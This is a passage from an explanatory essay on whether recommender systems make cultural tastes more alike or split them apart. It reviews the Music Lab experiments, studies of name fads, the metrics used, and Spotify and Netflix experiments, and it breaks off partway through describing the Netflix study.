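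Arbitrary hits may not last. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts, two of the Music Lab researchers, inverted the popularity ranking for some of 12,207 new participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false popularity became real for most songs, though the best ones eventually recovered. Van de Rijt argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that such recoveries are normal. In every earlier experiment he reanalysed, the better options gained ground after a bad start. In a new experiment with enough choices for the trials to settle, the better option won every time.

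These recoveries are a good reason not to treat every hit as an accident. But they take time, and many songs leave the charts within weeks. They also require people to keep trying the better song, which they may not do if a recommender has stopped showing it.

Researchers sometimes test recommenders on simulated listeners, which may herd more than people do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 13 populations of language models, which recommended songs to later agents. Seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations away from their independent choices about nine times as much as it had moved people's downloads, or four times as much when the list was sorted. The comparison is rough because the people heard the songs, while the models only read the lyrics. More capable models herded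 less, and with a sorted list GPT-5 came close to the human figure.

### Names that rise fast and fall fast

Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens (2009) studied how fads end, using a century of first names in France and the United States. Names are suited to this because technology and advertising have little effect on them. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, names that rose faster fell faster. In the French data, a name that reached the same level of popularity 10% sooner then declined at a 12.5% higher rate. Charlene, Kristi and Tricia each peaked at about 0.2% of American baby girls. Charlene rose slowly from 1910 to about 1950 and declined slowly, while Tricia rose quickly around 1970 and by 1980 had fallen below the other two.

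Names that caught on faster were given to fewer babies in total. A recommender that promotes items because their popularity is rising steeply may therefore favor those that fewer people will adopt overall.

To find out why, Berger and Le Mens asked 661 expectant American parents how likely they were to choose each of 30 names. The parents saw no popularity figures, yet they were less interested in names whose use had recently risen sharply. They also rated how likely each name was to be a short-lived fad, and these ratings accounted for their reluctance. The parents seem to have noticed the trends in everyday life and avoided the rising names because they didn't want one that would soon look dated.

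The survey is the best evidence for this explanation, although it measured parents' intentions, not the names they later chose. The historical record alone can't establish a motive. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) models names as an infection that spreads with delay and memory, and fast-rising names also fall fast in this model, which doesn't assume that anyone dislikes fads. Even if parents avoid fads, people may worry less about a song they play alone than about a name their child will have for life. Berger expects the effect mainly for things people use to express something about themselves.

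### The fads that never happened

Berger and Le Mens tracked thousands of names, but many other studies of fads trace the rise and fall of a famous example. Denrell and Kovács (2015) argue in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* that this leads to wrong conclusions. In particular, it can make a rise in popularity appear to cause a further rise.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a song's popularity goes up or down by one step each month. Over four months there are 16 possible histories, and across them a rise is followed by another rise half the time. If we keep only the songs that look like fads, meaning those that climb two steps and end up back where they started, one history remains: up, up, down, down. In two of its three pairs of neighbouring months, popularity moves in the same direction both times, so the song seems to have momentum even though every move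 was random.

To test this on real data, Denrell and Kovács counted all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive between 1990 and 2006. Only about 3% ever reached ten mentions in a year. They estimated how a rise in one year affected a word's mentions in the next, allowing for its earlier popularity, its age and competition from other words. They repeated the analysis on the 977 words, such as "Lewinsky", that had passed 54 mentions in a year and later fallen below seven.

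| Sample | Coefficient on a recent rise | Expected mentions, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| All new words | −0.238 | About 21% fewer |
| Words that rose and fell | +0.111 | About 12% more |

For new words in general, a rise in popularity tends to precede a fall, but a researcher who looked only at the fads would conclude that rises lead to further rises. The positive figure is also statistically weak. Selection may not explain the whole difference, which was larger than in the researchers' simulations. Denrell and Kovács suggest that momentum might be real for words that are already popular, because only those are well known enough for people to see them as fashionable.

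This criticism doesn't undermine Berger and Le Mens's study, which Denrell and Kovács list among the exceptions that cover both popular and unpopular items. The negative coefficient for all words also agrees with the study's finding. But Denrell and Kovács offer a simpler explanation for the pattern, that newcomers quit more easily. If a song goes from 70 regular listeners to 100 in a month, at least 30 of them are new and may drop it next month, whereas if it goes from 99 to 100, far fewer may be new. This can't explain the results for names, since parents rarely rename a child, but it could easily explain why a song fades after a sudden rise.

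A streaming service is well placed to avoid the selection problem, because it has records of failed songs as well as hits. But some of the failed songs failed only because the system never showed them to anyone.

### Is attention moving on faster?

*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) measured how long topics stay popular. A hashtag stayed among the 50 most used on Twitter for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags peaked about as high as before, but they rose and fell faster. Rises and falls also became steeper in film ticket sales, phrases in books, Google searches and Reddit discussions, but hardly changed in scientific citations and visits to Wikipedia pages.

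Their explanation is that people produce and consume more material in the same amount of time. In their model, a topic grows because people imitate one another, and slows as they tire of it and as other topics compete for their attention:

growth = r × current volume × (1 − boredom − competition)

In a model of attention to a topic, people produce new content at one rate, and boredom builds up at the rate at which they consume it. If the topic has no competitors and its audience never forgets, doubling both rates makes attention reach the same peak in half the time, so the topic receives half as much attention in total.

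This is good evidence that popular topics turn over faster, but not that recommenders are responsible. The film data go back four decades and the book data a century, long before personalized feeds. The study also uses the same popularity cut-off every year, which makes the years easier to compare but leaves out topics that never reached the top. And people can drop a hashtag in twelve hours without any change in taste, for example because the football match it referred to has ended.

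### What a play count contains

An item's popularity depends on how much people like it, how much they copy others, and how heavily the service promotes it. For example, an app might promote Song X by showing it at the top of the page with a "trending" badge, while showing Song Y halfway down with no badge.

| | Song X | Song Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw it | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People who played it | 1,000 | 50 |
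| People who played it again a month later | 200 | 30 |

Song X has twenty times as many plays as Song Y. Much of that lead comes from promotion, since ten times as many people saw Song X. Dividing plays by the number of people who saw each song gives 10% for Song X and 5% for Song Y, but the badge and the better position could account for all of the remaining difference. Of the people who tried Song Y, 60% returned to it, compared with only 20% for Song X.

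The last comparison comes closest to measuring liking, but it is still biased against Song X. People who found Song Y halfway down the page with no encouragement probably already liked that kind of music. A fairer comparison would show both songs without a badge, in random positions, to similar people, and count how many returned to each song after the recommendations stopped.

If engineers train the next model on total plays, popularity bias will widen Song X's lead. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) compares this process to ants that follow the strongest scent trail and add to it as they walk, until they all use the same narrow path. It also points out that the result can be good, because popular items may be better and give people something in common. The play count can't show whether Song X is better, because a thousand plays by people who were copying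 one another might contain little more information than the first few.

### When personalization weakens a cascade

A personalized system weakens cascades when it keeps people's choices independent. If an app recommends shanties to Maya based on her listening history and the sound of the songs, without telling her what is trending, her reaction is new evidence of liking or disliking. The app can strengthen that evidence by giving new songs a trial and by giving more weight to whether people return to a song than to whether they start it.

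Research on TikTok suggests that a feed can move people away from shared hits. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that recommended videos became more individual over time rather than converging on trending content. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, gave automated accounts different interests and found that the feed kept reinforcing those interests and gradually showed less variety. So a feed can reduce the crowd's influence on a person while increasing that of their own past choices. These results may not describe the feed today, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits reproduce poorly and soon go out of date.

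A system strengthens cascades when it uses early popularity to decide what people see next, for example by showing hits to new users, weighting the latest plays heavily, or filling a feed with whatever others are sharing. *Learning from Viral Information* (2022) models this for news. A widely shared story gives a reader more information than one private clue would, so favouring such stories can help people learn. But if false stories get ahead early, people see and share them more, and the false belief can persist even when most new information contradicts it. Similarly, a song with a lucky start can keep a better one from being heard.

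Personalization can also divide one large cascade into many small ones. With collaborative filtering, Maya may be following similar listeners without knowing it. Each group of similar listeners resembles one of the Music Lab worlds, with its own hits that depend partly on chance early plays. A small group has fewer early plays, so chance is likely to have more influence on its hits. But its members have more similar tastes, so one member's choice is a better guide to what another will enjoy.

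A streaming service could measure how much of a song's success is due to chance by running its own version of Music Lab. It would divide its users at random into eight groups, train a separate copy of the recommender on each group's plays, and give all eight the same new songs. If different songs became hits in different groups, early luck would explain much of their success. Hits shared by every group would be better evidence that people liked the songs, provided the groups hadn't all heard about them from the same friends, radio stations and advertisements.

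## What would count as homogenization or fragmentation

Suppose a streaming service split its users into eight groups and each group ended up with its own hits. People in the same group might then share more songs than before, and people in different groups fewer. Someone who compared two people in the same group would conclude that the recommender makes people more alike, while someone who compared people from different groups would conclude that it drives them apart. Critics of recommenders have made both complaints, usually without saying what they would measure.

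### Two complaints about feeds

Kyle Chayka, a staff writer at The New Yorker who wrote *Filterworld*, argues that feeds have flattened culture. In the Fresh Air radio interview *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us* (2024), he says recommendations have guided people into "conforming to each other". One of his main examples is the coffee shop. As a travelling journalist in the mid-2010s, he kept finding the same white subway tiles, reclaimed wood and fiddle-leaf figs in Tokyo, Los Angeles, Copenhagen and Berlin, although no parent company had told the owners to use them.

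In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his book *The Filter Bubble*, Eli Pariser worries about fragmentation. A filter bubble is the unique universe of information that personalization creates for each person. A golf channel has other viewers, but each person is alone in their bubble, so Pariser calls it a centrifugal force, "pulling us apart". In Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*, he describes two friends who searched Google for "Egypt". One got results full of news about the protests there, and the other got very different results.

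These claims are largely about different quantities. Pariser's is about how much two people's feeds overlap. Chayka's examples are mostly about whether the things on offer resemble one another, and whether a few of them get most of the attention. Both could be right, since a million listeners could each get different songs that all sound the same. Chayka also says in the Fresh Air interview that feeds are "atomizing our experiences", because nobody can tell what other people are seeing.

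His complaint has several parts. The Spectator's *Have we all become slaves to algorithms?* quotes him defining flatness as homogenisation but also as "a reduction into simplicity", which no measure of overlap would detect. The summary of a more recent interview, unSILOed's *Episode 663* (2026), lists homogenization, rapid fads and blockbuster dominance, any of which can happen without the others.

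The coffee shops are weak evidence that people have become more alike. Chayka told Fresh Air that he found them by searching for "hipster coffee shop" in each city, so their similarity isn't surprising. Read's *Are algorithms making us boring?* quotes a passage from Chayka's book that describes the customers as "a group of people similar to me". Cafés for travelling freelancers may have become more alike while other cafés in Tokyo stayed as different from Berlin's as before.

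### Variety, overlap and concentration

Suppose Maya listens only to bossa nova, Jonas only to folk and Priya only to metal, and all three listen the same amount. We need at least three measures to describe their listening.

Within-person diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. The simplest measure is the number of different genres that person plays.

Similarity between people is how far their consumption overlaps. A common measure is the Jaccard overlap:

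Jaccard overlap = (items that both people played) ÷ (items that at least one of them played)

The overlap between what two people have played runs from 0, when they share no items, to 1, when they have played exactly the same ones. Researchers measure a whole population by averaging this overlap across all pairs of people.

Concentration is how far total consumption is gathered on a few items. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, adds up the squares of the items' shares:

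HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each of the three genres has a third of all plays, so the HHI is 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33. The Gini coefficient, which the Music Lab researchers used for song downloads, instead measures how unequal the items are:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × n² × average x)

where xᵢ is the number of plays of item i and n is the number of items. It runs from 0, for perfect equality, to nearly 1.

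Now suppose pop becomes popular, and each of the three listeners gives it 60% of their plays and their own genre 40%. Each person now listens to two genres instead of one. Pop has 60% of all plays and the other genres have about 13% each, so the HHI is 0.36 + 3 × 0.018, or 0.41. Any two listeners share one genre out of three, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33. Each person's listening is more varied, but the listeners are more alike and total listening is more concentrated. The table adds two more cases, and its Gini coefficients include all four genres in every row.

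| | Genres per person | Jaccard overlap | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plays only their own genre | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Each plays 60% pop and 40% their own genre | 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Each divides their plays equally among bossa nova, folk and metal | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Everyone plays only pop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Pariser's fear resembles the top row and Chayka's resembles the bottom row, but in both rows each person plays a single genre. Evidence that people's listening has narrowed therefore doesn't favor either complaint over the other. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) measures individual narrowing and overlap between people separately for a similar reason, since people may each narrow into a different niche.

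Concentration isn't a substitute for similarity either. Between the first row and the third, the three listeners go from sharing nothing to being identical, while the HHI and the Gini coefficient stay the same. Homogenization is a rise in similarity between people and fragmentation is a fall in it, so only the Jaccard column measures them directly.

Even that column has a weakness, because it counts a single play as much as a thousand. In the second row, any two people both give 60% of their plays to pop, but their Jaccard overlap is only 0.33. It would still be 0.33 if each of them had played pop just once.

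### What the recommender replaces

Homogenization and fragmentation are always relative to a baseline. Researchers' choice of baseline can reverse their finding, and so can how long they follow people, whether they count songs, artists or styles, and whether they let the supply of music change.

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, the study that first made this debate precise, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) asked whether recommenders help niche products or reinforce hits. They started with a market of two products, white and black. Suppose that 70% of customers would choose white on their own, that the system always recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and that half of the customers accept its recommendation. If white is ahead, it gets everyone who accepts and 70% of the rest, or 85% of sales. If black is ahead, white gets only 35%. In their 2008 draft, Fleder and Hosanagar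 calculate that white's share settles at 85% about 73% of the time and at 35% the rest of the time. The leading product therefore ends up with about 80% of sales on average instead of 70%, and sometimes it is the product that fewer customers would have chosen on their own.

The draft then simulates 50 customers and 50 products placed on a map. Customers prefer nearby products but don't know about every product. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that occasion. The draft compares standard collaborative filtering with a version that penalizes products that are popular with everyone.

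| | Gini coefficient of sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Standard collaborative filtering | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Version that marks down popular products | 0.74 | 1.83 |

The last row shows what researchers now call the diversity paradox, in which individuals consume a wider range of things while total consumption becomes more concentrated. People discovered new products, but often the same ones that others were discovering. Not every recommender produces the paradox, since the standard version also narrowed individuals' purchases. When recommendations made people aware of products without an extra push to buy them, the version that gives popular products less weight slightly reduced concentration.

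All these results use a world without recommendations as the comparison. Fleder and Hosanagar also tried a world in which customers see a list of the five best-selling products, where sales had a Gini coefficient of 0.85. Both recommenders made sales less concentrated than that list did. So the same software increases concentration when it adds to people's own searching and reduces it when it replaces a bestseller list.

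Chayka accepts something like this. In On the Media's *Micah Speaks To Kyle Chayka About The Filter World*, he describes how YouTube's recommender revived city pop, a Japanese genre from the 1970s and 1980s, and brought it to an American audience long before a record executive could have. His complaint is more convincing if the alternative to the recommender is an independent radio DJ than if it is a top-40 station.

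*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) makes a more demanding comparison, between each system and an ideal one that knows exactly how much every person would enjoy every item. It counts only the similarity beyond what the ideal system produces, because some similarity is a sign that the recommender is working. Two people who both love fado, for example, should end up with many of the same songs.

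Their simulation had 100 people and ten new items in every round. When the systems retrained in every round, all of them except random recommendation made people more alike than the ideal system did. This was true both for people the system considered similar and for pairs chosen at random. A system that recommended the most popular items had the largest effect on random pairs, and one that matched items to people by their descriptions had the smallest. Systems also tended to make the people they served badly the most similar to their nearest neighbours.

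Chaney and colleagues found that matrix factorization and the description-based system could homogenize choices to a similar degree, even though matrix factorization spread consumption less evenly across items. This is further evidence that a Gini coefficient can't replace a measure of similarity. They also assumed that tastes never change, so their results show that a recommender can homogenize what people choose without changing their preferences.

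### The time span, the unit and the supply

Chaney and colleagues also ran a version in which each system was trained only once. People became slightly more alike soon after the training, but the extra similarity then disappeared, so a researcher would have found homogenization only by measuring early. With repeated training, the extra similarity kept growing.

The unit of comparison can matter just as much. Suppose that last year Maya played one jazz hit and nine folk songs, while Jonas played the same hit and nine metal songs. This year each of them plays ten jazz songs, with none in common. Measured by song, their overlap has fallen from 0.05 to 0, which is fragmentation. Measured by style, it has risen from 0.33 to 1, which is homogenization. The song may be the right unit if the worry is that people have nothing to talk about, but the style is probably the right one if the worry is that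 whole traditions are losing their audience. Pariser's two friends likewise read about the same country and differed only in which pages they saw.

Fleder and Hosanagar kept the catalogue fixed, which let them isolate the recommender's effect on buyers. But much of Chayka's argument is about producers, such as musicians who put a catchy hook at the start of a song because TikTok rewards it. If every musician did this, songs would become more alike even if listeners' choices overlapped no more than before, and a study with a fixed catalogue could not detect that change.

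Changes in supply can also distort the measures. If four songs each get a quarter of all plays, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the HHI is 0.25. If the service adds four songs that nobody plays, the HHI stays at 0.25 but the Gini coefficient across the catalogue rises to 0.5, even though listening hasn't changed. On a service that adds thousands of barely heard tracks every day, a rising Gini coefficient may reflect the new uploads more than any change in what people listen to.

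Leek (2026), in *Temperature Zero for Culture*, looked at supply directly by mapping 18,000 food places onto London's high streets. On average, two randomly chosen streets shared almost half of their mix of cuisines, and the streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive. The map covers one moment, so it doesn't show whether the streets are becoming more alike. Similarity between streets is also a poor guide to how varied people's meals are. If every street had the same ten cuisines, the streets would be identical, but each resident would have more choice nearby than if every street had a single cuisine found nowhere else.

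Leek also gives a mathematical reason to expect sameness. Many systems learn by minimizing the squared error of their predictions, and the prediction that does this best is an average. When a system has little data about a user, it therefore predicts something close to what most people like, which is right for new users. But the average is conditional on the user's data, so after a thousand plays of bossa nova, the prediction for Maya should be much closer to her own taste than to the crowd's. On this argument alone, more data should help a good deal, although Leek says it won't solve the problem. Any sameness that remains among long-standing users needs another explanation, such as popularity bias in the data.

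### A two-year simulation of shopping and listening

Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation of Amazon shoppers and Last.fm listeners is the most thorough recent attempt to measure all three quantities. They ran it with adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, where the adoption rate is the chance that a simulated person takes an item from the recommended list.

The simulated people are based on real Amazon shoppers and Last.fm listeners. After filtering, the Amazon data contain 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data contain 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. The Amazon items seem to be product categories, since the paper's examples include "coffee" and the full dataset has more than 900,000 products. Two shoppers who buy different brands of coffee would therefore count as having bought the same item.

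Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight algorithms. Six use only records of who consumed what, and two also use information about the people and the items. They set up each algorithm on six months of real data, then ran the loop for 24 monthly rounds. Each day, a simulated person picked as many items as the real person had picked that day. The recommender offered the simulated person a list of 20 items and retrained on the accumulated choices at the end of each month. They repeated every combination five times.

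They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient and similarity with the average Jaccard overlap. They also used a Gini coefficient for individual diversity, calculated over the items that one person had consumed, with a lower figure meaning more diversity. They compared the results for different adoption rates at the end of the two years, and also held the adoption rate fixed and followed the population from month to month.

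| | Higher adoption compared with lower, after two years | Change over the two years at a fixed adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity, Amazon | Slightly higher for most algorithms | Falls |
| Individual diversity, Last.fm | Much higher | Falls |
| Concentration, Amazon | Generally higher | Rises, then slows |
| Concentration, Last.fm | Little different | Rises, then slows |
| Similarity, Amazon | More than doubles for three algorithms | Rises |
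| Similarity, Last.fm | Between slightly lower and 15% higher | Falls very slightly |

The left column shows the diversity paradox, at least for Amazon: recommendations appear to broaden each person's consumption while concentrating consumption overall. In the right column, however, individual diversity falls month after month in both datasets and at every adoption rate. Heavier use of recommendations gives people a more diverse starting point, but their diversity then declines in much the same way.

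Four months earlier, largely the same team had also used Amazon purchases in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) and reported that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. The 2026 paper calls such apparent increases illusory.

On Amazon, the choice of algorithm strongly affected how concentrated purchases became. With one called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of total purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while electrical outlets lost 86% of their sales. In the initial accuracy test, SpectralCF had recommended only about 2% of the items. ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to occur alongside a person's earlier choices, had recommended 61%, and it concentrated purchases much less.

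On Last.fm, the same eight algorithms produced hardly any homogenization. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to sparser data, since a few hundred listeners spread over thousands of artists rarely overlap to begin with. But sparsity depends partly on what is counted. Counting musical styles instead of artists would have shown more overlap between listeners, and the results might have looked more like Amazon's.

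### Evenness is not breadth

The decline in individual diversity depends on an unusual measure. Each person's Gini coefficient includes only the items she has already consumed, so it measures how evenly she spreads her plays among them, not how many there are.

Suppose Maya has played two artists 50 times each. Her Gini coefficient is 0, the most diverse score possible. She then tries ten new artists and plays each of them once. She has now played twelve artists instead of two, but her Gini coefficient rises to 0.74, which this measure treats as a large drop in diversity.

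A better measure is the effective number of artists, which is 1 divided by the HHI of Maya's own plays. It equals the actual number of artists when her plays are evenly spread among them, and is lower otherwise. Maya's effective number rises from 2 to about 2.4, which seems to fit someone who has tried a few new artists but mostly kept to her old favourites.

The measure can also drift when habits stay the same. Suppose Priya consistently gives three artists about 60%, 30% and 10% of her plays. If she has played each artist once so far, her Gini coefficient is 0. After thirty plays it will be about 0.33, because the longer record reveals the unevenness that was there from the start. The simulated people began with several months of real history, so this can explain at most part of the decline.

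Barlacchi and colleagues noticed the difference between evenness and breadth in one case. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, individual diversity was higher when more people followed the recommendations, yet the top artists gained practically no new listeners. They concluded that people were dividing their plays differently among artists they already knew, not exploring. An appendix plots how many items each person covers, but they don't use this in their argument.

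A clearer test would draw the same number of plays, say 100, from each person's record for each month and count the different artists among them. That would measure breadth without making people with longer histories look broader in their tastes. Measures of overlap between people need a similar correction, because as shoppers buy from more of 1,448 categories over two years, their lists will have more in common even if their habits never converge.

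### What happens when nobody follows the recommender

Individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero. At zero, nobody took a recommendation, so recommendations can't have caused the fall.

The likely cause is how the simulated people choose for themselves. Most of the items they consider are either popular with everyone or already in their own history. The formula for their choices also makes popular items more attractive to people whose past consumption is more uneven. Someone who starts to favour a few items is therefore drawn more strongly to popular items, which can make her consumption even more uneven. Real people may behave this way, but the researchers assumed this behaviour in their simulation.

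An earlier simulation also produced narrowing without a recommender. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) set out to explain why people on sites with recommenders consume increasingly similar items even when they don't follow the recommendations. In their model, people's own habits narrow what they consume. Recommendations partly counteract this narrowing but also make people more like one another, which is the diversity paradox again.

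To measure a recommender's effect, we have to compare what happens with and without it over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average person's Gini coefficient, which rises as diversity falls, goes from 0.50 to 0.60 over two years without recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 with them. Both groups lose the same amount of diversity, and the people without recommendations end up with less of it. Someone who tracked only the recommender's users would see their loss and might wrongly blame the recommender.

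Barlacchi and colleagues report roughly this pattern, so calling the increase in individual diversity illusory goes too far. Their comparison between adoption rates shows what difference the recommender makes. Following people from month to month shows whether their consumption is becoming more or less diverse, whatever the cause. Someone who cares about the variety in people's lives needs to know this overall change, while someone deciding whether to change or regulate the recommender mainly needs to know the recommender's effect.

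The evidence that the recommender is responsible is stronger for similarity between people. In the Amazon simulation, similarity rose over time even when nobody followed the recommendations, but it ended up higher when more people did. For three of the algorithms, it was more than twice as high at full adoption as at none. Shoppers made the same number of purchases in each version, so longer purchase histories can't explain the difference. The result does depend on the assumption that shoppers accept recommendations at a fixed rate, however dull the recommendations become.

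The zero-adoption group is the hardest part to reproduce on a real service. People who ignore recommendations probably differ in other ways from people who follow them, and they still hear about the same hits from friends who follow recommendations.

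## What experiments and studies of streaming show

The largest experiments on Spotify and Netflix compare one recommender with another, without a group that received no recommendations. They can show what happens when a service personalizes or improves its recommender, but not what would happen without one. Studies of people who join a streaming service can compare their listening before and after. But joining also gives people millions of songs at no extra cost per song, and the effect of that is hard to separate from the effect of the recommendations.

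### Personal picks against a popularity list

From 18 April to 2 May 2019, Spotify tested a way of introducing people to podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analyses the results for 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. For 405,401 users, selected at random, a neural network filled the row with ten podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their own gender, age group and country.

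| | Popular podcasts | Personal picks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who streamed a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36% |
| Podcast streams per person | 0.077 | 0.099 | +29% |
| Within-person diversity (entropy) | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.5% |
| Distance from the average listener | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
| Gini coefficient of streams | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7% |

All of the extra streaming came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues estimate that these people streamed about 1.5 podcasts each, while those who would have streamed something whichever list they saw streamed slightly less when their recommendations were personalized.

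The third row uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly someone's streams are spread over Spotify's 13 podcast categories:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … )

where each s is one category's share of the person's streams. It is 0 for someone who plays a single category and 0.69 for someone who divides her streams equally between two. The fourth row measures how far each person's mix of categories is from the average mix. Compared with the popularity list, then, personal picks made each person's listening narrower, made people less alike and spread total listening over more podcasts.

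The fall in within-person diversity is the least certain of these results. It was measured only among people who streamed something, and the personal picks brought in extra people who may have had narrower interests to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect for people who would have streamed a podcast from either list, and found a fall of 11.3%. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age are enough to correct for differences between these people and the rest. If we include everyone and count people who streamed nothing as having zero diversity, average diversity rises by 21%, simply because more people streamed something.

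The study also had very little listening to measure, since the first two rows of the table imply that people who streamed anything averaged about one and a half podcasts. Much of their entropy probably comes from the way Spotify labels podcasts, because each stream is divided equally among all the podcast's categories. *World's Best Parents* has four category tags, so one episode gives a listener an entropy of 1.39. Someone who plays one comedy podcast and one news podcast, each with a single tag, gets half that. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

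The fall in concentration doesn't depend on tags, because the Gini coefficient is calculated from individual podcasts (the 1,000 most streamed in each group). But much of it comes from the choice of comparison. In the comparison group, all women aged 25 to 29 in Denmark, for example, saw the same ten podcasts, and almost any personalized list would spread listening more widely.

Personalized recommendations also raised podcast streaming by 56% on the home page and by 10% outside it. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect what people look for on their own. A simpler explanation is that the row of recommendations disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed a podcast, so a listener who found a podcast there would often have had to get the second episode from their library or the search page.

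### What happened when the podcast experiment ended

Holtz and colleagues tracked both groups until 17 July, eleven weeks after the experiment. The differences between them shrank quickly, and some disappeared, both on the home page and elsewhere in the app.

The study therefore meets the random-exposure condition for showing a preference shift and partly meets the condition about looking outside the feed, but the effect did not last. This is evidence against a lasting change in taste, though more exposure might still produce one. People saw an unchanging list of ten podcasts for at most two weeks, and the list disappeared once it had worked.

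Spotify's later changes also make the fading harder to interpret. The company briefly removed the row, then brought back the personalized version lower on the page in late May for all users, including the comparison group. After that, the two groups could have become more alike because the first lost interest or because the second caught up. The weeks before the relaunch are a better test, since neither group had the row for most of that time.

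Holtz did this analysis as an intern at Spotify, and four of the five other researchers worked there. This gave them data that outsiders rarely get, including data from the weeks after the experiment. It also meant Spotify's product plans determined how long the clean comparison lasted.

### Narrower playlists and narrower listeners

The podcast experiment provides little evidence about people who have used recommendations for years. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied about 70 billion music plays by more than 100 million users in the first 28 days of July 2019, focusing on paying subscribers. They placed every song in a 40-dimensional space in which songs that often share a playlist are close together. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs she plays and the centre of her listening,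 so a higher score means narrower listening.

Suppose bossa nova and folk are at right angles in this space, and Maya plays one bossa nova song and one folk song equally often. The centre lies halfway between them, and her score is 0.71. If she plays two nearly identical bossa nova songs instead, her score is close to 1. A measure that only counted songs would give both cases the same diversity score.

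Anderson and colleagues calculated two scores for how varied each subscriber's listening was. One covered "organic" listening, which includes searches, the subscriber's own collections and playlists by other users. The other covered "programmed" listening, which includes personalized playlists, radio stations generated from a song, and playlists by Spotify's editors. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was narrower.

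They also compared subscribers whose listening had become more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 with those whose listening had become less diverse. The first group had shifted towards playlists they made themselves and away from programmed listening. Diversity was fairly stable overall, with a correlation of 0.56 between subscribers' scores at the start and end of the year.

These findings are observational, and Anderson and colleagues say that they don't establish causation. People may turn to a radio station when they want more of the same and search for music themselves when they want a change. Someone whose interests are widening for other reasons may also start making more playlists. Programmed listening includes editors' playlists and charts, so the comparison isn't strictly between listeners' own choices and algorithmic recommendations.

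Narrow recommendations can still broaden a person's listening overall. Suppose Maya divides her own choices equally between folk and bossa nova, for a score of 0.71, and a personalized playlist then gives her only fado, which is at right angles to both. The playlist scores 1, the narrowest possible. But if she ends up playing the three styles equally, her total score falls to 0.58, which means her listening has become more diverse.

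Separating organic from programmed listening can also understate the recommender's influence. If Jonas hears a song on a personalized playlist, saves it and plays it from his library for a year, all but the first play count as organic. Shakespeare and Roth tracked how listeners take up recommended songs in this way in *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (2021). Listening looked considerably less organic once they accounted for where people had first found the music.

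The paper by Anderson and colleagues also reports a one-week experiment that randomly varied the order of songs in seven Spotify playlists, each devoted to a decade of music, for 540,000 users of the free service. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's past listening instead of by popularity raised plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad ones. Skips also rose, by about 3% and 5% respectively. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's listening became narrower, so it doesn't show that the earlier association is causal.

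Spotify has a commercial reason to care how broadly people listen. Among the least active subscribers, the narrowest listeners were 30 percentage points more likely than the average user to have left a year later, while the broadest were 5 points more likely. Free users with broad tastes were also much more likely to start paying. But people who love music may both listen more widely and keep their subscriptions, in which case recommending more variety to other users wouldn't make them stay.

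### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Netflix regularly keeps a small share of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender to measure the combined effect of its improvements. The experiment by Aridor and colleagues ran for 60 days from February to April 2025 and covered 8,559,252 subscribers. The control group stayed on the version in use at the start, while the other group got every improvement as engineers released it. The improvements were routine, such as new model designs, new input data and separate ranking models for particular parts of the app. None was meant to favour more popular or less popular titles.

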